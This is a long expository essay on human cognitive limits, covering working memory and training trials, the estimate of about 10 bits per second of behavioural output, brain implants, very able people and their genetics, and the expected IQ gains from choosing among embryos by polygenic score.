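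Alan Baddeley instead proposed separate stores for words and images. In this theory, the sound of a word fades within seconds unless the person rehearses it, so people can remember as many words as they can repeat to themselves before the first one fades. Others think people forget because memories interfere with each other. Cowan points out that fading is almost impossible to tell from interference, because new material usually comes in as time passes.

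John Lisman and Marco Idiart suggested in 1995 that the limit comes from the timing of neurons. In their model, the neurons for each item fire together in a brief burst, and about seven bursts fit, one after another, into each cycle of a slower rhythm. If so, increasing working memory capacity would require shorter bursts or a slower cycle, and a larger brain would not necessarily have either. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ enormously in size.

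None of these explanations implies that physics limits the mind to holding four items at once. Some people already hold more than average with ordinary brain cells.

### Working memory and reasoning

In 2005, Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway combined data from more than 3,000 young adults and estimated a correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning ability, after allowing for measurement error. Phillip Ackerman and colleagues used a wider range of tests and found a correlation of 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence (g). Even the lower figure is about twice the correlation between brain volume and IQ.

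One possible reason is that reasoning problems come in steps. In a typical test, a person has to find the missing shape in a grid whose rows and columns follow several rules. Someone who has worked out one rule has to remember it while looking for the next. *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning* tested whether storing these partial solutions explains why the two abilities are correlated.

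If a correlation of 0.48 between working memory and reasoning were entirely causal, raising working memory by one standard deviation would add about 7 IQ points. That possible gain made training attractive. But something else, such as better control of attention, could improve both abilities and so produce the correlation. In that case, practice might raise scores on memory tasks without improving reasoning.

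### Did training make people more intelligent?

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* that training improved reasoning. Their task, the dual n-back, shows a square in a new position every three seconds while a voice reads out a letter. The person has to notice when the position or the letter matches the one *n* steps earlier, and the computer raises *n* as the person improves. About 35 young adults practised for roughly 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. They improved more on a reasoning test than a similar number of people who did not train, and those who trained for more days gained more.

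The experiment had serious weaknesses. The comparison group did nothing between the two tests, so the trained group could have done better because they expected to improve or tried harder. The psychologist David Moody also pointed out that the group with the least training had taken a different reasoning test from the others, which undermines the claim that more training produced larger gains. The other groups had 10 minutes for a test that normally takes 45, so they probably never reached its hardest questions.

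Expectations can greatly affect the gains measured after brain training. In 2016 Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues recruited students with two posters, one advertising brain training as a way to raise intelligence and the other advertising only a study. Both groups did the same hour of dual n-back. The students who answered the first poster gained 5 to 10 IQ points, while the others gained nothing. An hour of practice is very unlikely to raise intelligence by that much, so the gain probably came from the students' expectations or from the kind of person the poster attracted.

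Thomas Redick and colleagues published a better-controlled trial in 2013. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back. A second group spent as long on a visual search task that also became harder as they improved, and a third group did no training. Both trained groups became much better at their own task. But the dual n-back group did not improve more than the others on any of the tests of reasoning, knowledge, speed or working memory. With only 20 to 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a gain of a few IQ points.

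Combining many trials makes a small gain easier to detect. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues pooled 20 studies of n-back training and estimated a gain of about 0.24 SD, or three to four IQ points. A year later, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme analysed 145 comparisons from 87 publications, covering many kinds of working-memory training. Trained people improved on memory tasks similar to those they had practised, but they showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some kind of training.

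Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that studies with larger improvements in working memory did not report larger improvements in other abilities. If extra working memory were making people reason better, the two should have risen together. The small gains in Au's analysis therefore look more like the effect of expectations and weak comparison groups than of greater capacity. These trials, which lasted days or weeks, show that a few weeks of memory games won't make an adult noticeably more intelligent, but they don't rule out an effect from years of training or from training in early childhood.

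### The runner who remembered 79 digits

People can nevertheless become very good at remembering one kind of material. In *Acquisition of a memory skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described S.F., a student of average memory who practised repeating random digits for about an hour a day, several days a week. After more than 230 hours over about 20 months, his digit span had risen from 7 to 79.

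S.F. was a keen runner and turned groups of three or four digits into running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. When a group didn't work as a time, he sometimes treated it as a person's age. When there were too many groups to remember, he combined them into larger groups, which again had only about three or four parts each.

His working memory had not grown. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters, he could repeat only about six. His digit span also fell almost back to its starting level when they chose sequences he could not interpret as running times. After a session, he could still recall most of that day's digits, which shows that he was storing them in long-term memory.

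Notation gives everyone a similar benefit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a study of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. As definitions build on earlier ones, their fully expanded form grows exponentially longer, but the form people write stays about the same length. A mathematician who has learned the terms can therefore think about a complicated object as one chunk. This lets people solve harder problems with the same working memory, but only in subjects where they have learned the chunks.

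### Ten bits a second

The mind also seems to have a speed limit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A skilled typist, for example, copies about 120 words a minute, or two a second. If a word has five characters, the rate is:

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

Each character counts as only one bit because English is predictable. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but fast typists slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is 10 bits because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

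The limit appears even when finger speed doesn't matter. In one competition, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits of information. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to about 12 bits per second. Players of fast video games reach 7 to 10 bits per second, and even memory champions stay within about a factor of two of the estimate.

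Some activities appear to exceed 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech in 17 languages. Accounting for context lowers the speech figure, because listeners can often guess the next word. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word was in real conversations and found an average of 13 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates that people can select and prioritise information at only 3 to 4 bits per second. So 10 is a reasonable order of magnitude, but the exact number depends on the task and on how researchers count bits.

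The senses take in far more information than the brain uses in behaviour. A colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about 6 million of these cells, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and conclude that the brain takes in about 100 million times as much as it uses.

That ratio compares everything the eye's cells could transmit with a figure for the typist that leaves out anything that doesn't change the text. The eye also compresses the image before sending it to the brain. Zheng and Meister calculate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, and Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million. Even the lower estimate is a million times the typist's output.

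### Why so slow?

A neuron transmits about 2 bits per pulse, so one cortical neuron firing a few times a second can transmit information about as fast as a whole person expresses it. Slow neurons therefore don't explain the limit. The brain also has plenty of room to store what comes in. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who memorised 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes, while the brain's synapses could in principle store about 50,000 gigabytes.

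Zheng and Meister think the main reason is that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. A chess player who could examine many sequences of moves at once would have a great advantage, yet even grandmasters examine them one by one. They suggest that this limit dates back to the earliest brains, which steered an animal towards food. An animal can be in only one place, so it needs to decide only one thing about where to go next. If they are right, the limit comes from how brains evolved rather than from physics, and a brain made of the same cells could in principle think about several things at once. But the explanation is speculative, and nobody knows which circuits impose the limit.

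The main published objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Xie and Alanwar describe a comment by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, such as the constant small corrections that standing and walking require. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the case for conscious tasks was "pretty airtight".

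Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, measured 10 times a second. This estimate is probably too high, as 4.7 bits per letter is for English, because it ignores predictability. A knee's position is easy to predict from where it was a tenth of a second ago and from what the other leg is doing. But movement could well carry more than 10 bits per second even after correcting for this.

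Zheng and Meister also argue that the impression of seeing a whole detailed scene at once, which people may raise as an objection, is partly an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and the rest seems detailed because people can look at any part of it whenever they like. Their reply to the objection about unconscious learning is weaker. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes learned only about 2 bits about the angles of lines in their surroundings, but this is one simple property of what the kittens saw, so it doesn't show that all unconscious learning is equally slow.

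### Would a faster connection to a computer help?

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. Zheng and Meister predict that a person using such an implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone already allows.

Current interfaces are slower than that. Zheng and Meister report that one implant decodes imagined handwriting at 1.5 bits per second, while another decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by the same calculation as for the typist. *A High-Speed Visual BCI Based on Hybrid Frequency–Phase–Space Encoding* describes a system that uses scalp electrodes to detect which target on a screen a person is looking at, and that reached about 470 bits a minute, or 8 per second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance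 Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed about 5 or 6 bits per second with an ordinary mouse and less than half a bit with a simple brain-computer interface. These devices can be very valuable to someone who can't speak or move, but they give a healthy person little that a keyboard doesn't.

Better implants could still save effort and reduce errors. Jiang argues that they could also predict what a person is about to say, so that the person has to make fewer choices. But more electrodes mainly let a computer record more brain activity, much of which the person doesn't mean to express. A word active in the brain may be one the person is considering but will reject, so the person still has to choose and confirm the message. Jiang notes that existing measurements can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain, because they all rely on behaviour. If there is no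 such stream, an implant would have to speed up thinking itself to get far beyond 10 bits per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past this limit, but also that nobody knows why it exists.

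## What do the most able people show about the limits?

Whatever limits thought to about 10 bits per second, some people achieve far more at that speed than others. Their brains are made of ordinary neurons, so human tissue can do anything they have done. How much they reveal about the limits depends on how far above average they are, and on whether their ability has the same causes as the differences among other people.

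### How rare are very high scores?

On a bell curve, each further SD is much rarer than the last:

| Level | IQ | Share of people above it | People alive above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 SD | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 |
| 5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,400 |
| 6 SD | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

The last column is based on the assumptions that everyone alive belongs to one population with a mean of 100 and that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the scores anyone has checked. A test publisher would have to try out a new test on millions of children to find even one at 5 SD.

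Even researchers who specialise in very able people disagree about their scores. In *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*, Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015) studied 1,409 people who had taken US college entrance exams at age 12 and scored in roughly the top 0.03 percent. They converted the results to IQ and got an average of 176. In *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence*, Zabaneh, Krapohl and colleagues (2017) described almost the same people as having IQs above 147. On a bell curve, the top 0.03 percent begins at an IQ of about 151. The higher figures can't fit the curve, because only about six American children born each year would score above 170, and the sample supposedly contained more than 1,300 such people.

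The bell curve also explains why the most able person alive might seem to be at a limit when there isn't one. Among 8.3 billion people, the highest IQ should be around 195. Doubling the world's population would raise it by less than two points, because higher scores are so rare. So the record would barely move from one generation to the next, even if the brain had plenty of room to improve.

### Following the top one percent

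The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed very able American children since the 1970s. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, report that it covers more than 5,000 people in five groups. Researchers chose four groups at about age 12, using the SAT, a college entrance exam that most people take at 17 or 18. Few 12-year-olds come near full marks, so the exam can separate children who would all reach the top of an ordinary school test. The fifth consists of graduate students from leading science and engineering programmes.

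*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in either mathematics or verbal reasoning. At an average age of 33, just over half had doctorates, compared with about 1 percent of the general population. In the study's first two groups, which researchers had selected less strictly, 28 percent of men and 24 percent of women had doctorates. About 15 percent of the most able group held patents, compared with 1 percent of American adults. Although researchers had picked this group from a single exam in childhood, its members were about as likely to have a permanent or tenure-track post at a top-50 university as the graduate students in the comparison group.

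A second group did nearly as well. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) reports that of 259 equally able children from another talent search, 37 percent had doctorates and 9 percent had patents by age 40. Researchers selected both groups in childhood, rather than picking successful adults and then looking for early signs of talent.

### Does ability stop mattering above some level?

According to the threshold hypothesis, more intelligence makes little difference to creative achievement above a certain level, often put at an IQ of 120. If so, making able people more intelligent would achieve little, even if biology allowed it.

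The precocious-youth study contradicts this. Lubinski and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,975 participants that compared the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 percent in mathematical reasoning. On an IQ-like scale, the bottom quarter would score about 135 to 136, and the top quarter would start at 142. Twenty years later, the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* adds that the level of a child's ability predicts how much they achieve, while the balance between mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts the field in which they achieve it.

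The advantage is less clear on some measures, such as tenure. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* reports that 4.1 percent of two less strictly selected groups had tenure at a major research university after four decades. In Makel's much rarer group, 4.3 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university by age 40. The comparison is unfair to Makel's group, which had about ten fewer years to earn tenure, but it gives no sign of a large advantage.

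Tests of creative thinking don't support a threshold either. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* cites an analysis in which creativity scores correlated with IQ at 0.24 below an IQ of 120 and 0.20 above it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wai and Brown note that several of the studies that did find a threshold were small, and that estimates of where it lies vary between studies.

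The best evidence for a plateau concerns income. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a military entrance test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. But *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply, found that the relationship gets steeper near the top. The Swedish test also puts everyone above an IQ of about 125 in the same category, so it can't show whether an IQ of 150 brings higher pay than an IQ of 130.

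Ability therefore seems to keep mattering up to at least the top 1 in 10,000, or an IQ of about 156. Part of the advantage may come from the opportunities a high score brings. Wai and Brown report that, among equally able children, those who had more chances to study science outside the normal curriculum later earned more doctorates and patents.

### Do very able people have special genes?

If very high ability came from a rare mutation or a unique combination of genes, most brothers of very able people would lack it and score close to average. Something similar happens with severe intellectual disability, which often results from new mutations. Siblings of people with severe disability have an average IQ near 100, while siblings of people with mild disability average about 85.

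*Thinking positively* (Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2015) looked for the same pattern among the most able people. It used military test scores from 3 million Swedish men, including about 355,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. The top 5 percent scored an average of 1.98 SD above the mean, or an IQ of about 130. Their brothers averaged 112, their fraternal twins 114 and their identical twins 121. High ability therefore runs in families much as ordinary differences in ability do.

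Because fraternal twins share only about half of the DNA that varies, doubling the difference between the two kinds of twins gives a rough estimate of how much of the top scorers' lead is genetic:

2 × (1.39 − 0.95) ÷ 1.98 ≈ 0.44

Here 1.39 and 0.95 are the twins' average scores in SD. A fuller analysis put the heritability of high ability at 0.40 (margin of error 0.28 to 0.52), compared with 0.58 (0.53 to 0.63) across the whole range of scores. Shakeshaft and colleagues consider these results similar, but the margins don't quite overlap, so genes may matter slightly less for high ability than for ordinary differences. According to *Genetics and intelligence differences*, an earlier study of 11,000 twin pairs found a smaller gap, with heritability of 0.50 for the top 15 percent and 0.55 for everyone.

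The psychologist David Lykken suggested that genius depends on rare combinations of genes that work only together. Identical twins would share the whole combination and fraternal twins hardly ever would, so identical twins should be more than twice as similar as fraternal twins. In the Swedish data, the identical twins of top scorers kept 70 percent of their lead and the fraternal twins kept 48 percent. That is less than twice as much, so there is no sign of such combinations. But people tend to have children with partners of similar intelligence, which makes fraternal twins more alike and could hide the effect. An IQ of 125 is also far below the level Lykken had in mind.

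*A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (2018) compared DNA from a much more extreme group, 1,238 people in the top 0.03 percent, with DNA from 8,172 people in the general population. The genetic correlation between belonging to the top group and ordinary differences in IQ was 0.86. The variants that distinguish the top group are therefore mostly the same ones that distinguish a person with an IQ of 110 from a person with an IQ of 100. Three variants in one gene did seem to be linked specifically to very high ability, but studies of ordinary IQ or schooling found no such link.

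Very able people also seem to carry slightly fewer rare harmful variants. Spain and colleagues found 467 rare variants with a weak statistical link to being in the top group. For each one that was more common in the general population, 3.4 were more common among the able. With groups of these sizes, chance alone would have produced a ratio of 6.4, so the result suggests that the able carry fewer rare variants than expected, not that they have an excess of helpful ones. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* likewise found, in about 320,000 people, that rare damaging variants lower test scores.

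### Why "the same variants, more of them" suggests unused room

Suppose again that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, so that the average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000. If heritability is one half, a person with an IQ of 175 would have about 10,250 on average. On this model, such people are rare because having even 250 more favourable copies than average is very unlikely, but they would still have about 9,750 unfavourable copies. The calculation does not show whether intelligence would keep rising if all of those were replaced.

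AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but adding a random part wouldn't necessarily make it better. If people differ mainly because some brains have more faults, the most able may have the fewest, and a brain with no faults might be only a little better than theirs.

Rare damage to genes accounts for too little of the variation among adults to support the simplest version of this argument. But many common variants could be slightly harmful too. If so, there would still be room to improve, since even the most able people carry thousands of them. The genetic data can't show how intelligent a person without any of them would be.

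### Von Neumann and Ramanujan

People often cite the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan as evidence of how far human intelligence can go. Neither has a known IQ score, so the figures that circulate for them are guesses, and their work is better evidence.

Von Neumann, born in 1903, proved a founding theorem of game theory in 1928 and published a book on the mathematical foundations of quantum mechanics in 1932. In 1945 he wrote a report describing the basic design that most computers still use. Few people have made important contributions to so many fields. He had collaborators, though, and engineers who had worked on that design thought he received too much of the credit for it.

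The stories about von Neumann's memory and speed are less reliable. His colleague Herman Goldstine recalled asking him how *A Tale of Two Cities* begins and stopping him after 10 or 15 minutes of recitation. Goldstine's account is firsthand, but he published it 15 years after von Neumann's death. The claim that von Neumann could divide eight-digit numbers in his head at the age of six also comes from recollection, and nobody tested it under controlled conditions.

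Ramanujan, born in 1887, grew up poor in southern India and learned much of his advanced mathematics from a single book of formulas. He filled notebooks with more than 3,000 results, mostly without proofs. The mathematician Bruce Berndt later worked through them with colleagues and found very few errors. Some of the results were already known in Europe, but many were new.

In the best-known story about Ramanujan, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy mentioned arriving in a taxi numbered 1729, which he thought was a dull number. Ramanujan replied at once that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Hardy told the story himself, so it probably happened. But the same sums appear in Ramanujan's papers, so he may have remembered the answer instead of working it out on the spot.

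Von Neumann had private tutors and a wealthy family, while Ramanujan had little formal training and lost his college scholarship because he neglected every subject except mathematics. Ramanujan is therefore good evidence that a person can reach the top of a field without expert teaching, but not that they can do so without practice, since he spent years on little besides mathematics. He is weaker evidence about general intelligence (g), because his known achievements are all in one subject.

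### Savants and people with extraordinary memories

Some people have one ability far beyond the normal range without being unusually intelligent. Savants have a striking skill alongside a disability. Kim Peek, who partly inspired the film *Rain Man*, reportedly knew thousands of books by heart, but scored 87 on an IQ test and depended on his father for everyday tasks. He was born without a corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Other savants can name the weekday of almost any date, a skill some practise for hours a day.

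People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on most days since childhood. In 2012 Aurora LePort and colleagues tested 11 of them, checking their memories against records where possible. The participants were remarkably accurate about their own lives, but did about as well as other people on most laboratory memory tests. A year later Lawrence Patihis and colleagues found that people with this kind of memory form false memories as easily as anyone else. Many also have obsessive habits, such as repeatedly going over past days, which may help them remember those days.

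Memory champions learn through training to memorise a shuffled pack of cards in under a minute. In 2003 Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared ten leading memorisers with ordinary people and found no difference in intelligence or brain structure. Nine of the ten used the method of loci, imagining each item at a different point along a familiar route. In 2017 Martin Dresler and colleagues taught the method to beginners. After six weeks the beginners could recall about 60 words from a list of 72, up from fewer than 30.

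Remembering so much did not make any of these groups better at reasoning. Nobody knows whether biology allows one person to have both von Neumann's reasoning and Peek's memory. Peek's brain developed very differently from most people's, and his memory may not have been possible without his disabilities.

### Is the ceiling at least this high?

Very able people do not generally have unusually large brains. Einstein's weighed about 1,230 grams, less than average. So a brain of ordinary size, made of ordinary cells, can produce work like Einstein's or von Neumann's, and any theory of the brain's limits has to allow for that.

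Looking only at people who succeeded does little harm to this argument, because a single genuine case is enough to prove that something is possible. It would ruin an estimate of how often gifted children succeed, because people remember von Neumann for his success and forget the equally gifted children who did not succeed.

Luck is a more serious objection if the aim is to produce more such people. Some of it affects only careers, such as who gets a good teacher or a university post, but chance events also shape each brain as it develops, and so affect ability itself. The identical twins of Sweden's top scorers had the same genes and grew up in the same homes, yet they averaged 121, compared with 130 for the top scorers. The twins kept 70 percent of the lead over the population average of 100, though part of the gap is test error. If the same share held at higher levels, the identical twins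 of people who scored 175 would average only about 152. Copying the genes of the most able people would therefore not reliably reproduce their ability.

Training might also explain more of their success than ability does, though early, intensive training is not the usual route to the very top. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on more than 34,000 top adult scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. Of the chess players who ranked in the world's top ten either among under-14s or among adults, nearly 90 percent were in only one of the two groups. World-class adults had also practised their own field less than those just below them, and had spent more time on other fields when young.

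These comparisons are weaker evidence about ability. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1 percent of children on cognitive tests and the top 5 percent of adult earners are 99 percent different people. But even if all those children became top earners, four in five top earners would still be other people. Comparing only elite performers can also mislead. Someone who was a weak player at 12 can join the elite only with some other advantage, so early skill can look useless or harmful within the elite even when it helps in the population as a whole.

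Evidence on health suggests that high intelligence is linked to benefits rather than hidden drawbacks. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review, reports that people with high IQs are less likely to develop physical or mental disorders. *The association between intelligence and lifespan is mostly genetic* combined data on about 1,400 pairs of twins and found that more intelligent people live slightly longer, mainly for genetic reasons. Most of this evidence comes from people within the normal range of intelligence, so it could miss harms that appear only at the extreme.

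The clearest drawback seen among the most able people is that they have fewer children. In Lubinski's most able group, 65 percent of men and 69 percent of women had no children at about age 33, and the women averaged 0.44 each, compared with 1.59 for American women in their early thirties. But the figures were similar for the graduate students and for other women with advanced degrees, so long education and demanding careers are a more likely cause than any biological effect of high intelligence. Many in the group also still had time to start a family.

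## How much could choosing among embryos raise intelligence?

Very able people mostly have slightly more of the favourable versions of common variants than other people. Choosing among embryos could give a child more of them without changing any gene. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors collect a woman's eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory, which usually produces several embryos. A technician can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence. The doctors then implant the embryo with the highest score. The gain in IQ depends on how many embryos the couple has and how well the score predicts differences between siblings.

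### How a polygenic score works

To build a score, researchers need many people who have taken a test and given a DNA sample. For each of perhaps a million variants, they estimate how much test results rise or fall with each copy of one version. Neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so several can seem to have an effect when only one does. A statistical method shares the effect out among the neighbours and shrinks estimates that are probably due to chance. The score for a new person, or an embryo, is then a sum over all the variants:

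score = sum of (estimated effect per copy × number of copies)

Suppose there were only three variants, worth 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 IQ points per copy. An embryo with two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third would score 0.7. An embryo with one copy of the first, two of the second and one of the third would score 0.8, so the couple would choose the second embryo.

Researchers check the score on people who were not in the original group. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested such a score on 919 young Greek men. It accounted for 4.3 percent of the variance in their cognitive test results, which is a correlation of √0.043, or about 0.21.

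A score's correlation with intelligence among unrelated people usually exaggerates how well it can tell embryos apart. People with high scores tend to have parents with high scores, who are often better educated and give their children a better start. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that scores work partly by predicting a person's ancestry and parents. Embryos from one couple have the same ancestry and parents, so that part of the prediction doesn't help to choose between them. The relevant measure is the within-family effect, which researchers estimate by testing whether the sibling with the higher score also does better on an intelligence test. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that this check is especially important for companies that sell embryo selection, because their product is a comparison of genomes from the same family.

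### The gain from the best of ten

Siblings also differ less in their scores than unrelated people do. About half of the genetic variance in a population lies between families and half within them, so the SD of scores among one couple's embryos is the population SD divided by √2. The average gain over an embryo chosen at random is therefore:

expected gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × within-family correlation × 15 ÷ √2

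The within-family correlation is the number of SDs by which IQ rises, between siblings, for each SD of the score. The expected maximum shows how far the best of *n* embryos stands out. If someone draws ten random numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, the largest will average 1.54. With a correlation of 0.45, which is close to the best recent estimate, ten embryos give:

1.54 × 0.45 × 15 ÷ √2 ≈ 7.3 IQ points

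The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of embryos, and for a correlation of 0.15, which a recent study of British twins found with a public score:

| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain at 0.45 | Gain at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

Going from five embryos to ten adds less than two points at the higher correlation, and another 90 embryos add less than five. A new embryo increases the gain only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones, and the difference is usually small. Karavani and colleagues estimate that even 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. They used an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 2.1 times, but the returns still diminish. A more accurate score helps more, because the gain is proportional to the correlation.

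The right measure of the benefit is the gain over the average embryo, because without the test doctors would have picked one more or less at random with respect to intelligence. Some comparisons use the lowest-scoring embryo instead, which makes the procedure look twice as effective. With ten embryos and a correlation of 0.45, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring would be almost 15 points.

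A couple could have conceived the best of their ten embryos by chance, without selection, so Algernon's law is hardly an objection to a single round of selection. For the same reason, one round is a poor way to produce people more intelligent than anyone who has lived, but it could make high ability more common. If every child gained 7.3 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, about one person in 170 would score above 145, compared with one in 740 now.

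### Why estimates run from 3 points to 11

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published an early estimate in 2014. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, reports that the best of ten embryos would average 11.5 points above a random one. They assumed an SD of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which is right for a genetic score that captures all of the heritability, if heritability is one half (15 × √(0.5 ÷ 2) = 7.5). Karavani and colleagues object that no available score comes close to this, but Shulman and Bostrom were estimating what the method might eventually do. Even so, in their abstract, reprinted in *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by MIRI, a research institute where Shulman had been a fellow, they predict that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

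Karavani and colleagues instead estimated how much a couple could gain using the scores available in 2019. They simulated embryos by combining the genomes of real people following the usual rules of inheritance, then picked the one with the highest score. The average gain was about 2.5 IQ points from five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, and 3 points from ten. These figures agree with the formula if the correlation between score and IQ is 0.21. But that correlation was measured in unrelated men. If it were half as strong between siblings, the gain from five embryos would be only about 1.3 points.

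Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates a limit between these two. Common variants appear to account for at least a third of the variance in intelligence test results, so a genetic score that captured all of their effects would have a correlation of about 0.57 with those results. Using it to choose among ten embryos would add 9 IQ points. The best score available in 2016 would have added about 3.

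Sasha Gusev thinks the limit is lower. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev uses an estimate from a large study of siblings, in which common variants accounted for only 14 percent of the variance in IQ within families. A score based on those variants could then have a correlation with IQ of at most √0.14, or 0.37, and choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 6 points. The public score available when Gusev wrote captured 4.9 percent of the variance, so choosing with it would add about 3.5 points.

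A common reply is that scores will keep improving as genetic studies grow. Karavani and colleagues give a formula for how fast:

variance explained = *h*² ÷ (1 + *M* ÷ (*N* × *h*²))

Here *N* is the number of people in the study, *M* is the effective number of separate variants, and *h*² is the share of the variance that the measured variants could explain if their effects were estimated perfectly. A score reaches half its maximum when *N* × *h*² equals *M*. Larger studies bring it closer to *h*², but Gusev is right that they can't push it past that limit. However, his limit covers only the common variants that such studies measure. Reading whole genomes could add rare variants, although researchers would need very large samples to estimate their effects.

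All four estimates use essentially the same arithmetic, and nearly all of the disagreement is about the correlation.

### A company's test on siblings

In April 2026, researchers at Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, published a much higher correlation. They built a score from UK Biobank data and public genetic studies, leaving out Biobank's siblings to test the score on them. Among 4,642 pairs of adult siblings, the score's correlation with Biobank's short reasoning test was 0.41 when they treated everyone as unrelated and only about an eighth lower, 0.36, within families. Among 736 pairs of American siblings and twins aged 9 and 10, who took a longer set of tests, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.36.

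The team then corrected for random error in the tests:

corrected correlation = measured correlation ÷ √(reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variance in test results that reflects lasting differences between people. It is about 0.61 for the Biobank test, and correcting for it raises the within-family figure from 0.355 to 0.46. The correction raises the children's figure to 0.41, and the two samples together give 0.45. Karavani and colleagues had expected that choosing among ten embryos would yield a gain of about 7 points only once genetic studies reached around ten million people, but on Herasight's figures that gain is already possible.

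Outsiders can't fully check this because the company sells the score and kept the details of how it was built secret. All three of the journal's reviewers asked for the full method. Two later accepted the refusal, while the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper. The editors published it with a note saying that nobody can independently verify how much variance the score predicts. Every author works for Herasight and owns part of it. They repeated the analysis with a score built from public data and report that their main conclusions held, but this does not verify how well the company's own score predicts. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before it is used to choose embryos, and that companies have little obligation to reveal the studies behind their services.

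The company's researchers also looked for side effects. Among the American children, those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD, fewer psychotic-like experiences and no significant increase in autistic traits. These comparisons were between children from different families, so better-off homes could explain some of the apparent benefits. The researchers also compared siblings to look for links with 19 diseases. Higher scores were mostly associated with lower risk, but only the link with high blood pressure remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of diseases tested. The sample was too small to rule out modest harm, and the participants were too young to provide much evidence about Alzheimer's disease. A study of this size could also easily miss any increase in autism resulting from its weak genetic correlation with intelligence.

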